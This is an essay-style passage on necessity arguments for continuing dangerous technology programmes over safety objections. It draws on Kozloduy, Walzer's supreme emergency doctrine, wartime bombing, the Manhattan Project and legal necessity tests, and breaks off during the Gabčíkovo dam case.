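# Necessity arguments for continuing dangerous technology programmes over internal safety objections

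## What a necessity argument is and whom it overrules

A necessity argument is the claim that a programme must continue, even though it may kill people, because stopping would be worse for the whole community. The people in charge of a programme usually make this argument in reply to someone whose job is to judge safety and who has told them to stop. Supporters of the American hydrogen bomb argued this way in 1949 and 1950, and leaders of AI companies have done so in recent years.

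A small example comes from Bulgaria's Kozloduy nuclear plant, which supplied half of the country's electricity. One winter around 1992, the plant needed an urgent repair that would almost certainly take longer than the 72 hours the staff could manage without shutting down the reactor. Officials travelled from Sofia to tell the managers that the plant had to keep running or the country would have power cuts. The managers shut the reactor down. The journalist Richard D. North recounts this in *An ill wind blows some good* (1995), based on what the plant's deputy manager, Ivan Ivanov, told him. North does not record whether the power cuts came.

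### Programme, overseer, objection, override

A programme is a sustained effort to build or operate a technology, under someone who can decide whether the effort continues. Examples include weapons projects, virus laboratories, crewed spacecraft and power stations. A programme is dangerous if it could kill people by failing or, in the case of a weapon, by working as intended.

An overseer is a person or body inside or attached to the programme whose task is to judge its safety, such as an advisory committee, a safety board or a responsible engineer. Newspapers and protest groups are not overseers because they hold no such post, even if they know just as much about the danger. Some overseers have only advisory power, while others have a veto and can stop the programme.

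A safety objection is an overseer's stated judgement that the programme should stop, wait or change because of the harm it may cause. An engineer's unstated doubt does not count. An override is a decision to continue without answering a safety objection. Managers can answer an objection by repairing the fault or by bringing evidence that changes the overseer's mind.

An overseer may also relax its own rule, which is a waiver rather than an override. During the heatwave and drought of summer 2022, the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, waived its requirements on thermal discharges so that five reactors could keep running, and it reported no effect on nuclear safety. At Kozloduy, the officials from Sofia wanted an override but did not get one, because the managers, who were acting as their own overseers, controlled the reactor.

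### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A grave harm threatens the whole community.
2. The harm will come, or is more likely to come, if the programme stops.
3. Nothing less dangerous than the programme would avert it.
4. The programme's own risk is smaller than the risk it averts.
5. Those in charge may make this judgement for everyone, against their overseers.

Therefore the programme must continue, and the safety objection does not stop it.

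Few people who make a necessity argument state all five premises. As Ivanov remembered it, the officials from Sofia offered a single sentence about power cuts, which covers premises 1 and 2. For their argument to hold, it also had to be true that the country could not get through a few days by importing or rationing electricity, that running a reactor in need of urgent repair was less dangerous than going those few days without it, and that the decision was theirs.

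The list resembles an older one, the conditions that philosophers who think some wars are justified have traditionally required a war to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* sets out six: a just cause, a legitimate authority to wage it, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality (the good achieved outweighs the bad caused) and last resort (no less harmful way exists). All but right intention have a rough counterpart above. The argument does not need right intention, because a minister who is mainly worried about her career may still be correct that there will be power cuts.

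A necessity argument needs the premise that the harm is grave. If the harm is slight or falls on only a few people, continuing might still be the better choice, but an ordinary decision procedure, in which the overseer's objection has its normal place, can reach that result without an exception. How grave the harm must be is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the mature view of the American political theorist Michael Walzer requires at least a threat to "the ongoingness of the community".

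Premise 2 requires that the programme be able to prevent the harm. If a country has a deadly shortage of electricity because storms have brought down its transmission lines, running a reactor will not help. Nor can the ministry count deaths from cold that would occur even with the reactor running as a reason to keep it running.

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, in *In Defence of Necessity* (2023), distinguishes them with the case of children suffering from heat in a locked car. A passer-by smashes the window with somebody else's valuable antique war club, although a brick is within reach and would work just as well. Rescuing the children matters far more than the club, but using the club was still unjustified because the brick made it unnecessary. An act can also be necessary but disproportionate, such as breaking a woman's arm to keep her from stepping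 into a puddle when no gentler method would have stopped her.

Uniacke argues against Uwe Steinhoff, who would merge the two requirements into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war also favours a merger of sorts, comparing every available option, including doing nothing, by its balance of good and bad, but it treats this as a technical point of little practical importance. Uniacke's separation is more useful for assessing a programme. Whether imported power would cover the shortfall is mainly a prediction, which a grid engineer can make. How large a chance of a radioactive release a country should accept to avoid blackouts is a value judgement, on which the engineer has no special standing. Both judgements come before anyone knows the outcome, so "risk" in premise 4 has to mean the harms that might follow, each weighted by its probability.

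Premise 5 concerns the right to decide. If the first four premises are true, continuing is the less harmful course. It does not yet follow that the minister may continue over the safety board's objections, particularly when the country appointed the board to judge the size of the programme's own risk, which is one half of premise 4. The corresponding condition on war, legitimate authority, is also contested. Parry (2017) finds at least two distinct moral claims in it and argues that each needs its own evaluation. Premise 5 similarly claims two rights for those in charge, one to impose a risk on the public and another to overrule the people appointed to check them, and a government might well have the first without the second.

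A sceptic can object that this list is too long. The encyclopedia's entry on war warns against treating the six conditions as a checklist, because only proportionality and last resort are strictly required. A war without a proper authority behind it might still be the least awful option available. By the same reasoning, if running the reactor is the least harmful option, premises 1 and 5 seem unnecessary. The objection is sound as a point about which course is best, but a necessity argument concludes that particular people may take that course over an unresolved objection. For that they need a reason to depart from the normal procedure, which the gravity of the harm supplies, and the standing to do so.

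Political scientists call this kind of departure securitization, a concept developed in the 1990s by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in Copenhagen. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains it as a speech act in which someone in authority declares that a thing with a claim to survival faces an urgent, existential threat, and so claims the right to act outside the established rules. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until a relevant audience accepts it.

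An overseer's power consists of rules, such as inspections, signatures and licence conditions. A minister who persuades the audience that the nation's survival is at stake can set these rules aside, and so override a safety board without finding a mistake in its report. At Kozloduy the audience that mattered was a few plant managers, and they were not persuaded. The theory does not determine whether a given threat is real. Some of its critics argue that the climate crisis is so dire that governments should securitize it.

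### Four arguments that resemble it

Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning makes the same comparison as premise 4, between what happens if a programme continues and what happens if it stops, but it requires only a net gain, not an emergency. It also takes account of the safety board's estimate through the usual channels, and it doesn't treat the better option as a wrong. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that a person's duties have provisional force and that she must weigh them against one another when they clash. If she does so conscientiously, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dirty hands explains, nobody can charge her with wrongdoing, whatever she may regret. Some who plead necessity claim instead that the rule they are breaking still binds them, and that they have what Walzer named dirty hands, the condition of someone who does what is right on balance and still commits a wrong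 by doing it.

Treating necessity as an exception, rather than as a routine calculation, raises the question of how the choices came to be so few. According to the same entry, leaders' pleas of necessity should "ring hollow" if they then make no effort to change the circumstances that left them so few choices.

Bernard Doroszczuk, the president of ASN, raised a related worry before French parliamentarians in May 2022, at a hearing recorded in OPECST's *Présentation du rapport de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) pour l'année 2021* (2022). The utility EDF had found cracks in pipework joined to the main cooling circuit of several reactors and had chosen to shut reactors down, in a winter when the fleet was already short of capacity. Doroszczuk blamed the weakness of the electricity system mostly on a lack of safety margin and foresight. Speaking of proposals to run some reactors beyond 60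 years, he warned that their continued operation must not become the "variable d'ajustement" (the thing that gives way) in a badly calibrated energy policy. When a country has no spare capacity, any bad inspection report will tend to cause an emergency.

Pressure of schedule or prestige is easier to distinguish from necessity in principle. A missed launch date or a humiliated agency is a loss to the programme and the people who run it, so premise 1 fails. Uniacke discusses a parallel in the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse law-breaking that was the lesser evil in an emergency. A driver whose licence has expired may have the defence if she is taking a badly injured person to hospital, but not if she is late for work and cannot find a taxi. In practice, managers present a slipped deadline as a blow to the nation's standing and then as a threat to its security. A fair test is to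 ask them to describe the harm without mentioning the programme. Proof that they also had selfish motives does not refute their argument, though. In Uniacke's account, even an opportunist can have the defence, provided that she acts as someone with the justifying reason would.

In a necessity argument, "must" means that people ought to do something, though they could do otherwise. The entry on dirty hands illustrates this with the bombing of German cities in the Second World War, which the British government could have refused to do. The claim that a technology is inevitable uses "must" in a different sense, that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. If it will arrive at the same time and in the same form regardless, then stopping makes nothing worse, so premise 2 is false and there is no reason to continue over an objection. People who speak of inevitability often mean, more specifically,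 that if we stop, others will continue and the result will be worse. This rival premise is a version of premise 2, and it needs evidence about the others.

Last, those in charge may reply that the overseers are wrong about the danger. This happened at Kozloduy in October 1995, about three years after the visit from Sofia, when experts met to discuss restarting the plant's Unit 1. They discussed in particular whether its pressure vessel, the steel container around the core, could withstand a thermal shock under pressure. A German and a French institute, both from a consortium that advised the regulator, wanted further analysis and an examination of samples before start-up. The IAEA's *Meeting in Sofia Concerning the Restart of Kozloduy Unit 1* (1995) records the answer of Gidropress, the Russian design organisation, that the margins were sufficient for about 12 months of operation before anyone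 took samples. The two sides disagreed about the condition of the steel, and if Gidropress was right, Bulgaria needed no emergency to justify the restart.

European Voice (1995) reported that the authorities saw no need for concern, and also that Bulgaria would face a serious energy crisis without the plant. These two replies need different evidence, and people who hold both can switch to the other when one is challenged. Someone who would keep the reactor running even if the overseers' estimate were correct is making a necessity argument.

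Unit 1 was not a clear case of an override either, because the Bulgarian regulator had agreed to the restart. It licensed the restart on several conditions: a shortened cycle of about six months, constant power, extra operator training, and preparations to take samples or anneal (heat-treat) the vessel afterwards. The objections came from the regulator's foreign advisers and, according to a document in the Laka Foundation's archive, from Western governments and the European Commission.

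### The cracked-reactor case

In an invented case, a country faces a winter without enough electricity. Its reactor safety board finds a crack in the pressure vessel of a working reactor, puts the chance of a major release of radioactivity over the winter at 1 in 100, and calls for a shutdown. The energy ministry expects 2,000 deaths from blackouts if the reactor shuts down and 50,000 deaths if a major release occurs. The ministry wants to run the reactor until spring.

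Hypothetical cases like this avoid arguments over historical detail, but they also give the participants facts that real people lack. The philosopher Henry Shue came to think that stories about torturing a terrorist to find a ticking bomb belong to "dreamland". The experts who met in Sofia had no agreed figure like 1 in 100.

Even with the figures fixed, it is not obvious what the two sides disagree about, because the board has spoken only about the reactor. Its members might accept the ministry's forecast of 2,000 deaths but deny that this many deaths would threaten the whole community. They might doubt that a shutdown would cause the blackouts, or think that rationing, imported power or a shorter run would avoid most of the harm. They might think the danger from the vessel outweighs the danger from the cold, and arithmetic could help settle only that dispute. Or they might agree with the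 ministry on all of this but insist that the decision belongs to the board, to parliament, or to the people who live downwind.

The ministry need not dispute anything in the board's report. Its own figures are relevant to premises 1, 2 and 4, but it has so far offered nothing to support premises 3 or 5. Which premise does each side reject, and what would change its mind?

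## When survival is at stake: the doctrine of supreme emergency

In the cracked-reactor case, the energy ministry expects winter blackouts to kill 2,000 people. That would be terrible, but the country would survive. Premise 1 requires a harm to the whole community that is grave enough to lift an ordinary rule. The best-known attempt to say how grave the harm must be comes from the ethics of war, where the rule forbids soldiers to attack civilians deliberately.

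### Walzer's two conditions

Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, spoke of a "supreme emergency" in 1939, when he wanted to mine neutral Norway's waters to cut off Germany's supply of Swedish iron ore. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, adopted the phrase for dangers that are both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Even in such an emergency, nobody may attack the innocent while other ways of fighting and winning remain.

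People at war rarely agree on how serious a danger is, so leaders tend to argue from how close it is, claiming that anything is permitted when defeat is imminent. Walzer responds by asking what defeat would bring. It could mean the loss of a strip of territory, a heavy indemnity, ruined reputations for the leaders, or the enslavement or murder of a people. Leaders can make the same argument in all of these cases, but only enslavement or mass murder clearly makes a supreme emergency. Walzer uses Nazism as his reference point.

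Churchill's first use of the phrase fails the test. Walzer calls the mining operation "a piece of expediency". The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and he thinks the British were hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to avoid defeat. The navy laid its mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day, and its ore supply was safe for the rest of the war.

Walzer judges the bombing of German cities differently, at least for the two years from the summer of 1940, when France had fallen and Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. In June 1940 British bomber crews still had orders to identify and aim at particular targets. After the German raid on Coventry that November, they were told to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 they were explicitly told to aim at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories. Crews could hit little else. Walzer cites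 a 1941 study which found that only a third of the aircraft that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Over the whole war the policy killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Walzer concludes that if bombing cities was the only way to prevent a Nazi victory, Britain was entitled to do it for as long as that remained true.

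In *Emergency ethics* (1988), a lecture at the US Air Force Academy, Walzer described a supreme emergency as a time when "our deepest values and our collective survival are in imminent danger". The lecture also narrowed his idea of dirty hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1973 essay applied the idea to a politician who buys votes from a corrupt ward boss with school construction contracts, and to one who orders the torture of a suspect to save hundreds of people from a bomb. The later account applies it only when the community itself faces death. This matters to defenders of a dangerous programme, because a bad winter or a lost technical lead might have been sufficient grounds in 1973 but almost certainly would not be under the later standard.

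### What dirty hands leave owing

Some philosophers think it is a contradiction to say that someone can act rightly and still do wrong. Kai Nielsen held that a leader in such a position chooses the lesser evil and is not guilty, though she will feel that she is. Absolutists also reject the idea of dirty hands, but for the opposite reason: they think she should not have done it.

Walzer replies that the people whom a leader harms in an emergency keep their rights. Leaders have to override those rights, he writes, "precisely because they are still there, in full force". The victims therefore have a complaint, and somebody owes them something.

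Walzer is clearer about what the wrongdoer should suffer than about what the victims should receive. In 1973 he wanted the politician with dirty hands to be punished or publicly shamed. He also approved of the British leaders' refusal after the war to honour Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, though this did nothing for bereaved families in Hamburg. Neil Levy and Tamar Meisels object that it makes little sense to punish people for doing what they had to do. The encyclopedia's entry adds that if all citizens share the guilt for what leaders do in their name, singling out one person is hypocritical. Harris's treatment is open to this complaint, since he carried out a policy that the government had approved.

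Walzer does say that Britain owed others an acknowledgment after the war that its mining of Norwegian waters broke international law. He thought the mining unjustified, but the same duty would apply to justified acts if the victims' rights survive. An energy ministry that ran the cracked reactor and pleaded dirty hands would owe the people downwind an honest account of what the safety board had found, and care and compensation if the vessel failed. A ministry that refuses these obligations is treating the residents' rights as if they had lapsed, and calling its choice tragic adds nothing to its cost-benefit case.

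### Whose survival counts

C. A. J. Coady, the Australian philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accuses Walzer of favouring states. Coady notes that when terrorist groups claim they had no alternative, Walzer dismisses this as a pretence, but he is not suspicious when a government bombing cities makes the same claim. Walzer conceded in 2004 that a group without a state might be justified if it faced genocide. Coady replies that this sets a higher bar for stateless groups than for states, because a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British. He also thinks Walzer fails to distinguish the lives of a community's members from its way of life. An occupied people may lose its freedoms but still cope, or even flourish in some ways, and it is not obvious that it may slaughter innocents to avoid occupation.

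Two defences answer part of this. In *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, Reiner (2015) argues that Walzer values communities only because they matter so much to the individuals in them, whose identities they shape. In *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, Lund (2011) finds the doctrine tightly limited and consistent with Walzer's wider views, including his condemnation of terrorism by groups without a state. Reiner gives a good reason to count the loss of a community as worse than the sum of its members' other losses, but that reason applies to any community, with or without a government. If a major release permanently emptied a fishing town near the reactor, the town would lose a way of life too, and its residents could use the ministry's argument against the ministry.

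A further difficulty arises when the threatened community is small. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, discusses an objection by Daniel Statman. Suppose a large aggressive state is about to exterminate a small, decent one, which can save itself only by using weapons of mass destruction that would kill more innocent people than it has citizens. The doctrine seems to permit this, so it cannot rest on choosing the outcome with fewer deaths. Benbaji answers that murderers who act on the belief that their victims have no moral worth, and who think they are doing good by killing them, commit a graver evil than people who reluctantly kill to stop them. This may save the doctrine for a war against Nazism, but it is little help to a ministry facing a power cut, since deaths from cold would not be murders of this kind.

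An enemy might also use the doctrine, as Jeremy Waldron discusses in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy (2004) gives the example of Serb leaders in the 1990s, who could have claimed that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to massacre and expulsion. He does not find the claim very plausible but thinks Walzer's wording leaves room for it. Anyone who uses survival to justify a programme should expect a rival to justify its own programme the same way.

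Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, keeps the structure of Walzer's view but raises the threshold. His "moral disaster" standard treats the deliberate killing of civilians as almost absolutely wrong, with an exception for a people facing extermination or expulsion from its land. The loss of political independence is not enough. Primoratz regards the British bombing campaign as an atrocity that no argument from emergency can justify. His standard is easier to apply than one based on "deepest values", and it would exclude most of what defenders of dangerous programmes say they fear.

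### Whether the bombing was ever necessary

Bellamy's most damaging objections are to Walzer's example. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, had favoured attacks on enemy population centres since the end of the First World War, and his view dominated the service for two decades. According to Bellamy, this is why ministers in 1940 seemed to have only two options, bombing cities or doing nothing. Another officer, John Slessor, had argued in lectures between 1931 and 1934 that aircraft should attack an enemy army's supply lines, communications and headquarters. American bombers did this to great effect before the Normandy landings in 1944.

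Bellamy also doubts that the bombing worked. German production in July 1944 was more than three times its level in February 1942. The immediate danger to Britain receded because the German air force failed to win control of British skies, and the bombing of German cities did not contribute to that failure.

The production figures are weaker evidence than they look because they don't show how much Germany would have produced without the bombing. Slessor's strategy also made most sense alongside an army in the field, and Britain had none in western Europe after June 1940. Even if Bellamy is right on every point, Walzer's doctrine forbids attacks on the innocent while other means are available, so Bellamy would have shown that Britain failed to meet the doctrine's terms. This would not refute the doctrine, but its defenders should worry if it fails in its best case.

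Bellamy's history also illustrates self-created necessity, an emergency that the party invoking it helped to bring about. A programme director who never funded the safer alternative can truthfully say, when the crisis comes, that no safer alternative exists. He does not automatically lose the right to act because of that earlier choice. The Londoners under German bombs had not chosen Trenchard's strategy, and the danger they faced was still real. But the history does undermine any claim by the air force that it had no part in the outcome.

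Bellamy wants an absolute ban on targeting civilians. The Canadian philosopher Brian Orend objects that no government will accept such a limit when its people's survival is at stake, and that it would be irresponsible to try. Bellamy answers that the ban still leaves leaders many options. In a supreme emergency, he would let pilots fly higher, although their bombs will stray further, and let soldiers fire when in doubt. He would permit almost any number of unintended civilian deaths if the target is military and important enough. He admits he cannot prove that fewer civilians would die under the ban.

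Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, challenges the distinction between intended and foreseen killing on which this answer depends. He argues that people who have moral reasons to act in a way they foresee will kill the innocent are already in a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the killing. On this view, every justifiable war involves dirty hands. A critic could say that an exception covering every war no longer limits anything. Even so, under Neu's argument, those who run dangerous programmes cannot excuse themselves by saying that nobody meant any harm.

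### Emergencies without an enemy, and acts that only risk killing

Most programmes defended as necessary outside wartime have no enemy. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether the doctrine can cover floods, asteroids and plagues, and tests this with an invented case. A new and deadly flu virus is emerging among poor farmers who live close to their pigs and ducks. The farmers do not know about the virus, and there is no time to explain. The only way to prevent a pandemic that would nearly wipe out "our" community is to isolate the farmers or force-feed them drugs with sometimes lethal side effects.

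Sandin concludes that a version of Walzer's doctrine applies to disease, because a disease can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can, but he doubts that the doctrine is defensible in either case. A doctrine about the survival of communities would seem to allow a measure that saves one small community but kills far more people, if they are scattered so widely that no other community is destroyed. Sandin finds this hard to accept.

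According to Benbaji, Statman thinks the exemption does not cover natural threats. In his view, the United States may not deflect an asteroid from New York onto Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of lives. The Libyans are bystanders, unlike Sandin's farmers, who are innocent but are the source of the threat. People who live near a reactor or a virus laboratory are also bystanders, so the case for harming them is weaker than the case for bombing an enemy's cities.

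The energy ministry, however, doesn't propose to kill anyone. The board itself estimates a 99% chance that the reactor will reach spring without a major release. Ordinary morality permits people to impose small risks on each other, as every driver does, so a defender of the ministry could argue that it doesn't need to invoke a supreme emergency. Running the reactor may indeed be acceptable under the normal rules if the risk is small and the benefit large. But the country appointed the board to apply those rules, and the board has decided against running the reactor, so the ministry still needs a reason to set that decision aside.

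Small risks also add up. If 100 governments each ran such a reactor through one winter, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one major release would be about 63%. If they all acted on a principle that permits them to continue, people would probably die, even though each government could say that it expected no deaths.

Benbaji describes a comparison from criminal law. A reckless killer foresees a risk and takes it unreasonably, while a negligent one fails to take precautions and may never have thought about the danger. Courts usually punish intentional killing more severely than reckless killing, although some philosophers think only the level of risk matters morally. Once officials have read the safety objection in the board's report, they can no longer claim that they did not foresee the danger, and if the risk was unreasonable, they were reckless.

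The comparison with bombing is weakest when the programme could cause the kind of disaster it is supposed to prevent. Walzer's one limit on emergency measures is that they must not bring about something even worse. Sandin points out that this is hard to check in a crisis, when people are frightened and short of time. He recalls that the scientists who built the atomic bomb calculated that it would not set off a chain reaction in the whole atmosphere, and he asks what would have happened if they had been wrong.

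Orend thinks a country in a supreme emergency does wrong whatever it does, but he offers five rules for acting prudently: treat emergency measures as a last resort, announce them publicly, appeal for outside help, act only for the sake of survival, and require a reasonable chance of success. Sandin replies that these rules are of little use in a real emergency, since a desperate country should try anything. He thinks most of them work better as ways of avoiding emergencies. The energy ministry could use them this way by publishing the board's finding and asking neighbouring countries for electricity, which might show that it had no emergency.

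### How a danger becomes an emergency

Walzer distrusted his own vocabulary, writing that "emergency" and "crisis" are "cant words, used to prepare our minds for acts of brutality". Securitization theory turns this suspicion into a method. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, places public issues on a scale, from matters the state ignores, through matters it handles by ordinary debate and budgeting, to matters it treats as so urgent that the ordinary rules no longer apply.

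Buzan and his co-authors describe the typical plot of a claim that an issue requires emergency measures: there is an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. Audiences are more likely to accept the claim when the speaker holds a position of authority and when the threat resembles something they already fear, such as tanks on a border. In a necessity argument, the way out is nearly always the speaker's own programme. An audience that accepts the whole plot therefore accepts premise 3, that nothing less dangerous would work, without hearing any evidence for it.

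The three scholars generally regard securitization as a failure of normal politics and prefer issues to return to ordinary bargaining. This is a reasonable default, but it has exceptions. Churchill's warnings in the summer of 1940 followed the same pattern as his warnings about Norwegian ore, but by then the danger was real. Telling the two cases apart requires Walzer's questions about how close the danger was and what defeat would bring.

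### When the emergency ends

A justification that depends on an imminent danger ends when the danger ends. Walzer thinks the emergency that might have justified bombing German cities was over by the summer of 1942. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, and Germany was suffering its first setbacks. The bombing went on for almost three more years and grew much heavier. Walzer believes the great majority of the German civilians it killed died after it could no longer be justified.

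Bellamy thinks that once a government starts attacking cities, it will find it very difficult to stop because of the cycle of attack and revenge. A large programme also acquires staff, factories and a place in every plan, all of which remain after the original danger has passed. One precaution is to decide in advance when the programme will end, as the Bulgarian regulator did in 1995 when it licensed Kozloduy's Unit 1 for a single shortened cycle.

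The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, had no such end date. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in early 1944, had reasoned that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In "Leaving the Bomb Project", his 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalled his shock when General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

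The Allies took Strasbourg in November 1944. There Samuel Goudsmit, scientific leader of the American intelligence mission Alsos, examined the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, which indicated that Germany was not close to having a bomb. Towards the end of that year James Chadwick, who led the British team, told Rotblat that the Germans had abandoned their project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

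Chadwick relayed the request, and the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier alleging that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat admitted that he had broken a security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. The agents had dated the conversations they reported, which allowed Rotblat to show that the conversations were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official reason was to be worry about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Rotblat left for Britain on Christmas Eve.

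Because of this condition he could not argue with his colleagues at the time, and he pieced together their reasons for staying from conversations before he resigned and long afterwards. The most common reason was scientific curiosity, as they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Some said it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers, and most, in his judgement, were content to let somebody else decide. He was recalling this after forty years, and he had a stake in how his decision compared with theirs.

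Rotblat was not an overseer, so his departure was not a safety objection and nobody overrode him. His account is still relevant because none of the reasons he reports concerns a German bomb. Saving lives in the Pacific was a serious aim that could support a new necessity argument, but that argument would need its own evidence. It would also be hard to justify under Walzer's standard, because the United States was not facing defeat by Japan. In petitions and reports in 1945, some of the project's scientists questioned using the bomb. Germany surrendered in May of that year, and the project tested its first bomb ten weeks later.

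## Whether there is no other way: tests from law and virus research

Premise 3 is that nothing less dangerous than the programme would avert the harm. If imported power or rationing would get the country through the winter, the energy ministry's forecast of 2,000 deaths is no reason to run a cracked reactor. The premise is easy to assert because the people who run a programme usually know much more about it than about the alternatives. Lawyers have long tested such claims, since people and governments who break a rule often plead that they had no choice.

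### What a state must show

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility. Article 25 sets the conditions under which a state that breaks an obligation to another state may plead necessity. It does not govern disputes between a ministry and its own safety board, but its conditions work well as tests there too. The drafters worded the article negatively, so that a state may not plead necessity unless it meets every condition. They had reason to be wary of the plea, since Germany's chancellor told his parliament in August 1914 that necessity knows no law, after German troops had entered Belgium and Luxembourg.

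The act must be the only way to protect the interest at stake. The plea fails if there is another lawful way, even one that is more expensive, less convenient or requires help from other states. In March 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It gave no legal justification but stressed that it had tried everything else, and no other state protested. The energy ministry could not claim to have tried everything else while a neighbour had electricity to sell, even at ten times the usual price.

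The interest must be essential, which is a lower threshold than Walzer's supreme emergency. Essential interests include the safety of civilians and the natural environment as well as the survival of the state. In 1893, for example, Russia banned sealing in part of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to exterminate the seals there. Two thousand deaths from cold would probably qualify, although they fall far short of a supreme emergency.

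A state pleading necessity must show with evidence that the peril is grave and imminent. Some scientific uncertainty is acceptable, but fear alone is not enough. In 1912 the Ottoman government told an arbitration tribunal that financial trouble excused its late payment of a debt to Russia. The tribunal agreed that a threat to a state's existence could be an excuse, but called it a "manifest exaggeration" to claim that paying 6 million francs would have endangered the empire.

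The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, or of the international community as a whole. Read literally, this is stricter than premise 4, because a state could not sacrifice its neighbour's essential interest even to protect a greater one of its own. The drafters read it more loosely, to mean that the protected interest must outweigh the others on a reasonable assessment. If the cracked reactor stood near a border, only the looser reading would let the ministry weigh deaths at home against a release that drifted abroad. Under the literal reading, the neighbour could object however the two compared.

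Finally, the state must not have contributed to the situation, a condition that also appears in criminal law.

Under Article 25, a state cannot plead necessity if the rule it broke excludes that plea. Some humanitarian treaties are designed for emergencies, so a state cannot cite the emergency to escape them. Safety rules can work the same way. If a country's reactor regulations already provide for winter shortages, for instance by specifying who may grant a waiver, a shortage does not justify ignoring them.

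Even a successful plea of necessity only suspends the obligation. The state must comply again once the peril has passed, and it may still owe compensation. Otherwise, it could make an innocent neighbour pay to protect the state's interests.

### The choice of evils

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes published in 1962, has a comparable rule for individuals. Under section 3.02, conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm is justifiable if that harm is greater than the one the law is meant to prevent. A typical case is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The defence is unavailable if another provision deals with the situation or if the legislature plainly meant to exclude it.

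The Code is more lenient than Article 25 in some ways. It does not require the harm to be imminent, though the similarly worded *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes does. It also starts from what the person believed was necessary, whereas a state must show that no other way existed. But the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was worse, according to *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022). An energy minister who sincerely believed that blackouts were worse than a radioactive release could therefore still lose.

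In *Codifying Necessity*, Hoffheimer finds that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the necessity defence, and that those states that have enacted one restrict it heavily. He describes the Code's version as "bad law almost everywhere". English judges rejected necessity as a defence to murder in 1884, in the lifeboat case of Dudley and Stephens.

### Emergencies of one's own making

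Under Article 25, a state that contributed substantially to an emergency cannot plead necessity, though a minor contribution does not bar the plea. The Model Penal Code's rule, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Justification*, is narrower. A person who recklessly or negligently caused the emergency loses the defence only for offences that require no more than recklessness or negligence.

Suppose a foreman carelessly floods a mine. To save twenty miners, he opens a sluice that he knows will drown two others. A jury could accept that opening the sluice was the lesser evil and acquit him of murder, but still convict him of negligent homicide. New York's harsher statute denies the necessity defence to anyone at fault for the emergency.

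Without such limits, the plea would reward neglect. A ministry that never builds a power line to a neighbouring country saves the money, while the people living downwind bear the risk. A government might even close off its own alternatives deliberately, and outsiders would struggle to prove it.

A complete ban on pleading self-created necessity could, however, hurt people who are not at fault. The residents who would freeze are no more to blame than Londoners in 1940 were for Trenchard's strategy. The foreman's case suggests judging the two acts separately, so that the ministry may take the less harmful course but its officials must answer for the neglect that left them so few choices. Article 25 is close to this in practice, since a state that loses the plea does not have to let its people die, but must accept responsibility and pay for the damage. The same reasoning may apply to a country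 or company that helps to start a race and then says it must continue.

### Hungary's plea for stopping a dam

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a joint system of dams on the Danube for electricity, flood control and shipping. The power station at Gabčíkovo, in Slovakia, would release water twice a day, when demand peaked. This required a reservoir of 60 square kilometres upstream and a second dam downstream, at Nagymaros in Hungary, to smooth out the surges. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and in October decided to abandon the dam.

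In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It argued that the scheme would lower the groundwater in the Szigetköz, a wetland plain, and make the reservoir stagnant, and that erosion below Nagymaros would damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia, which had inherited Czechoslovakia's side of the treaty, replied that Hungary was exaggerating and that engineers could fix most of the problems.

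The judges applied an earlier draft of Article 25 with almost the same conditions. They readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but rejected the plea on three other grounds.

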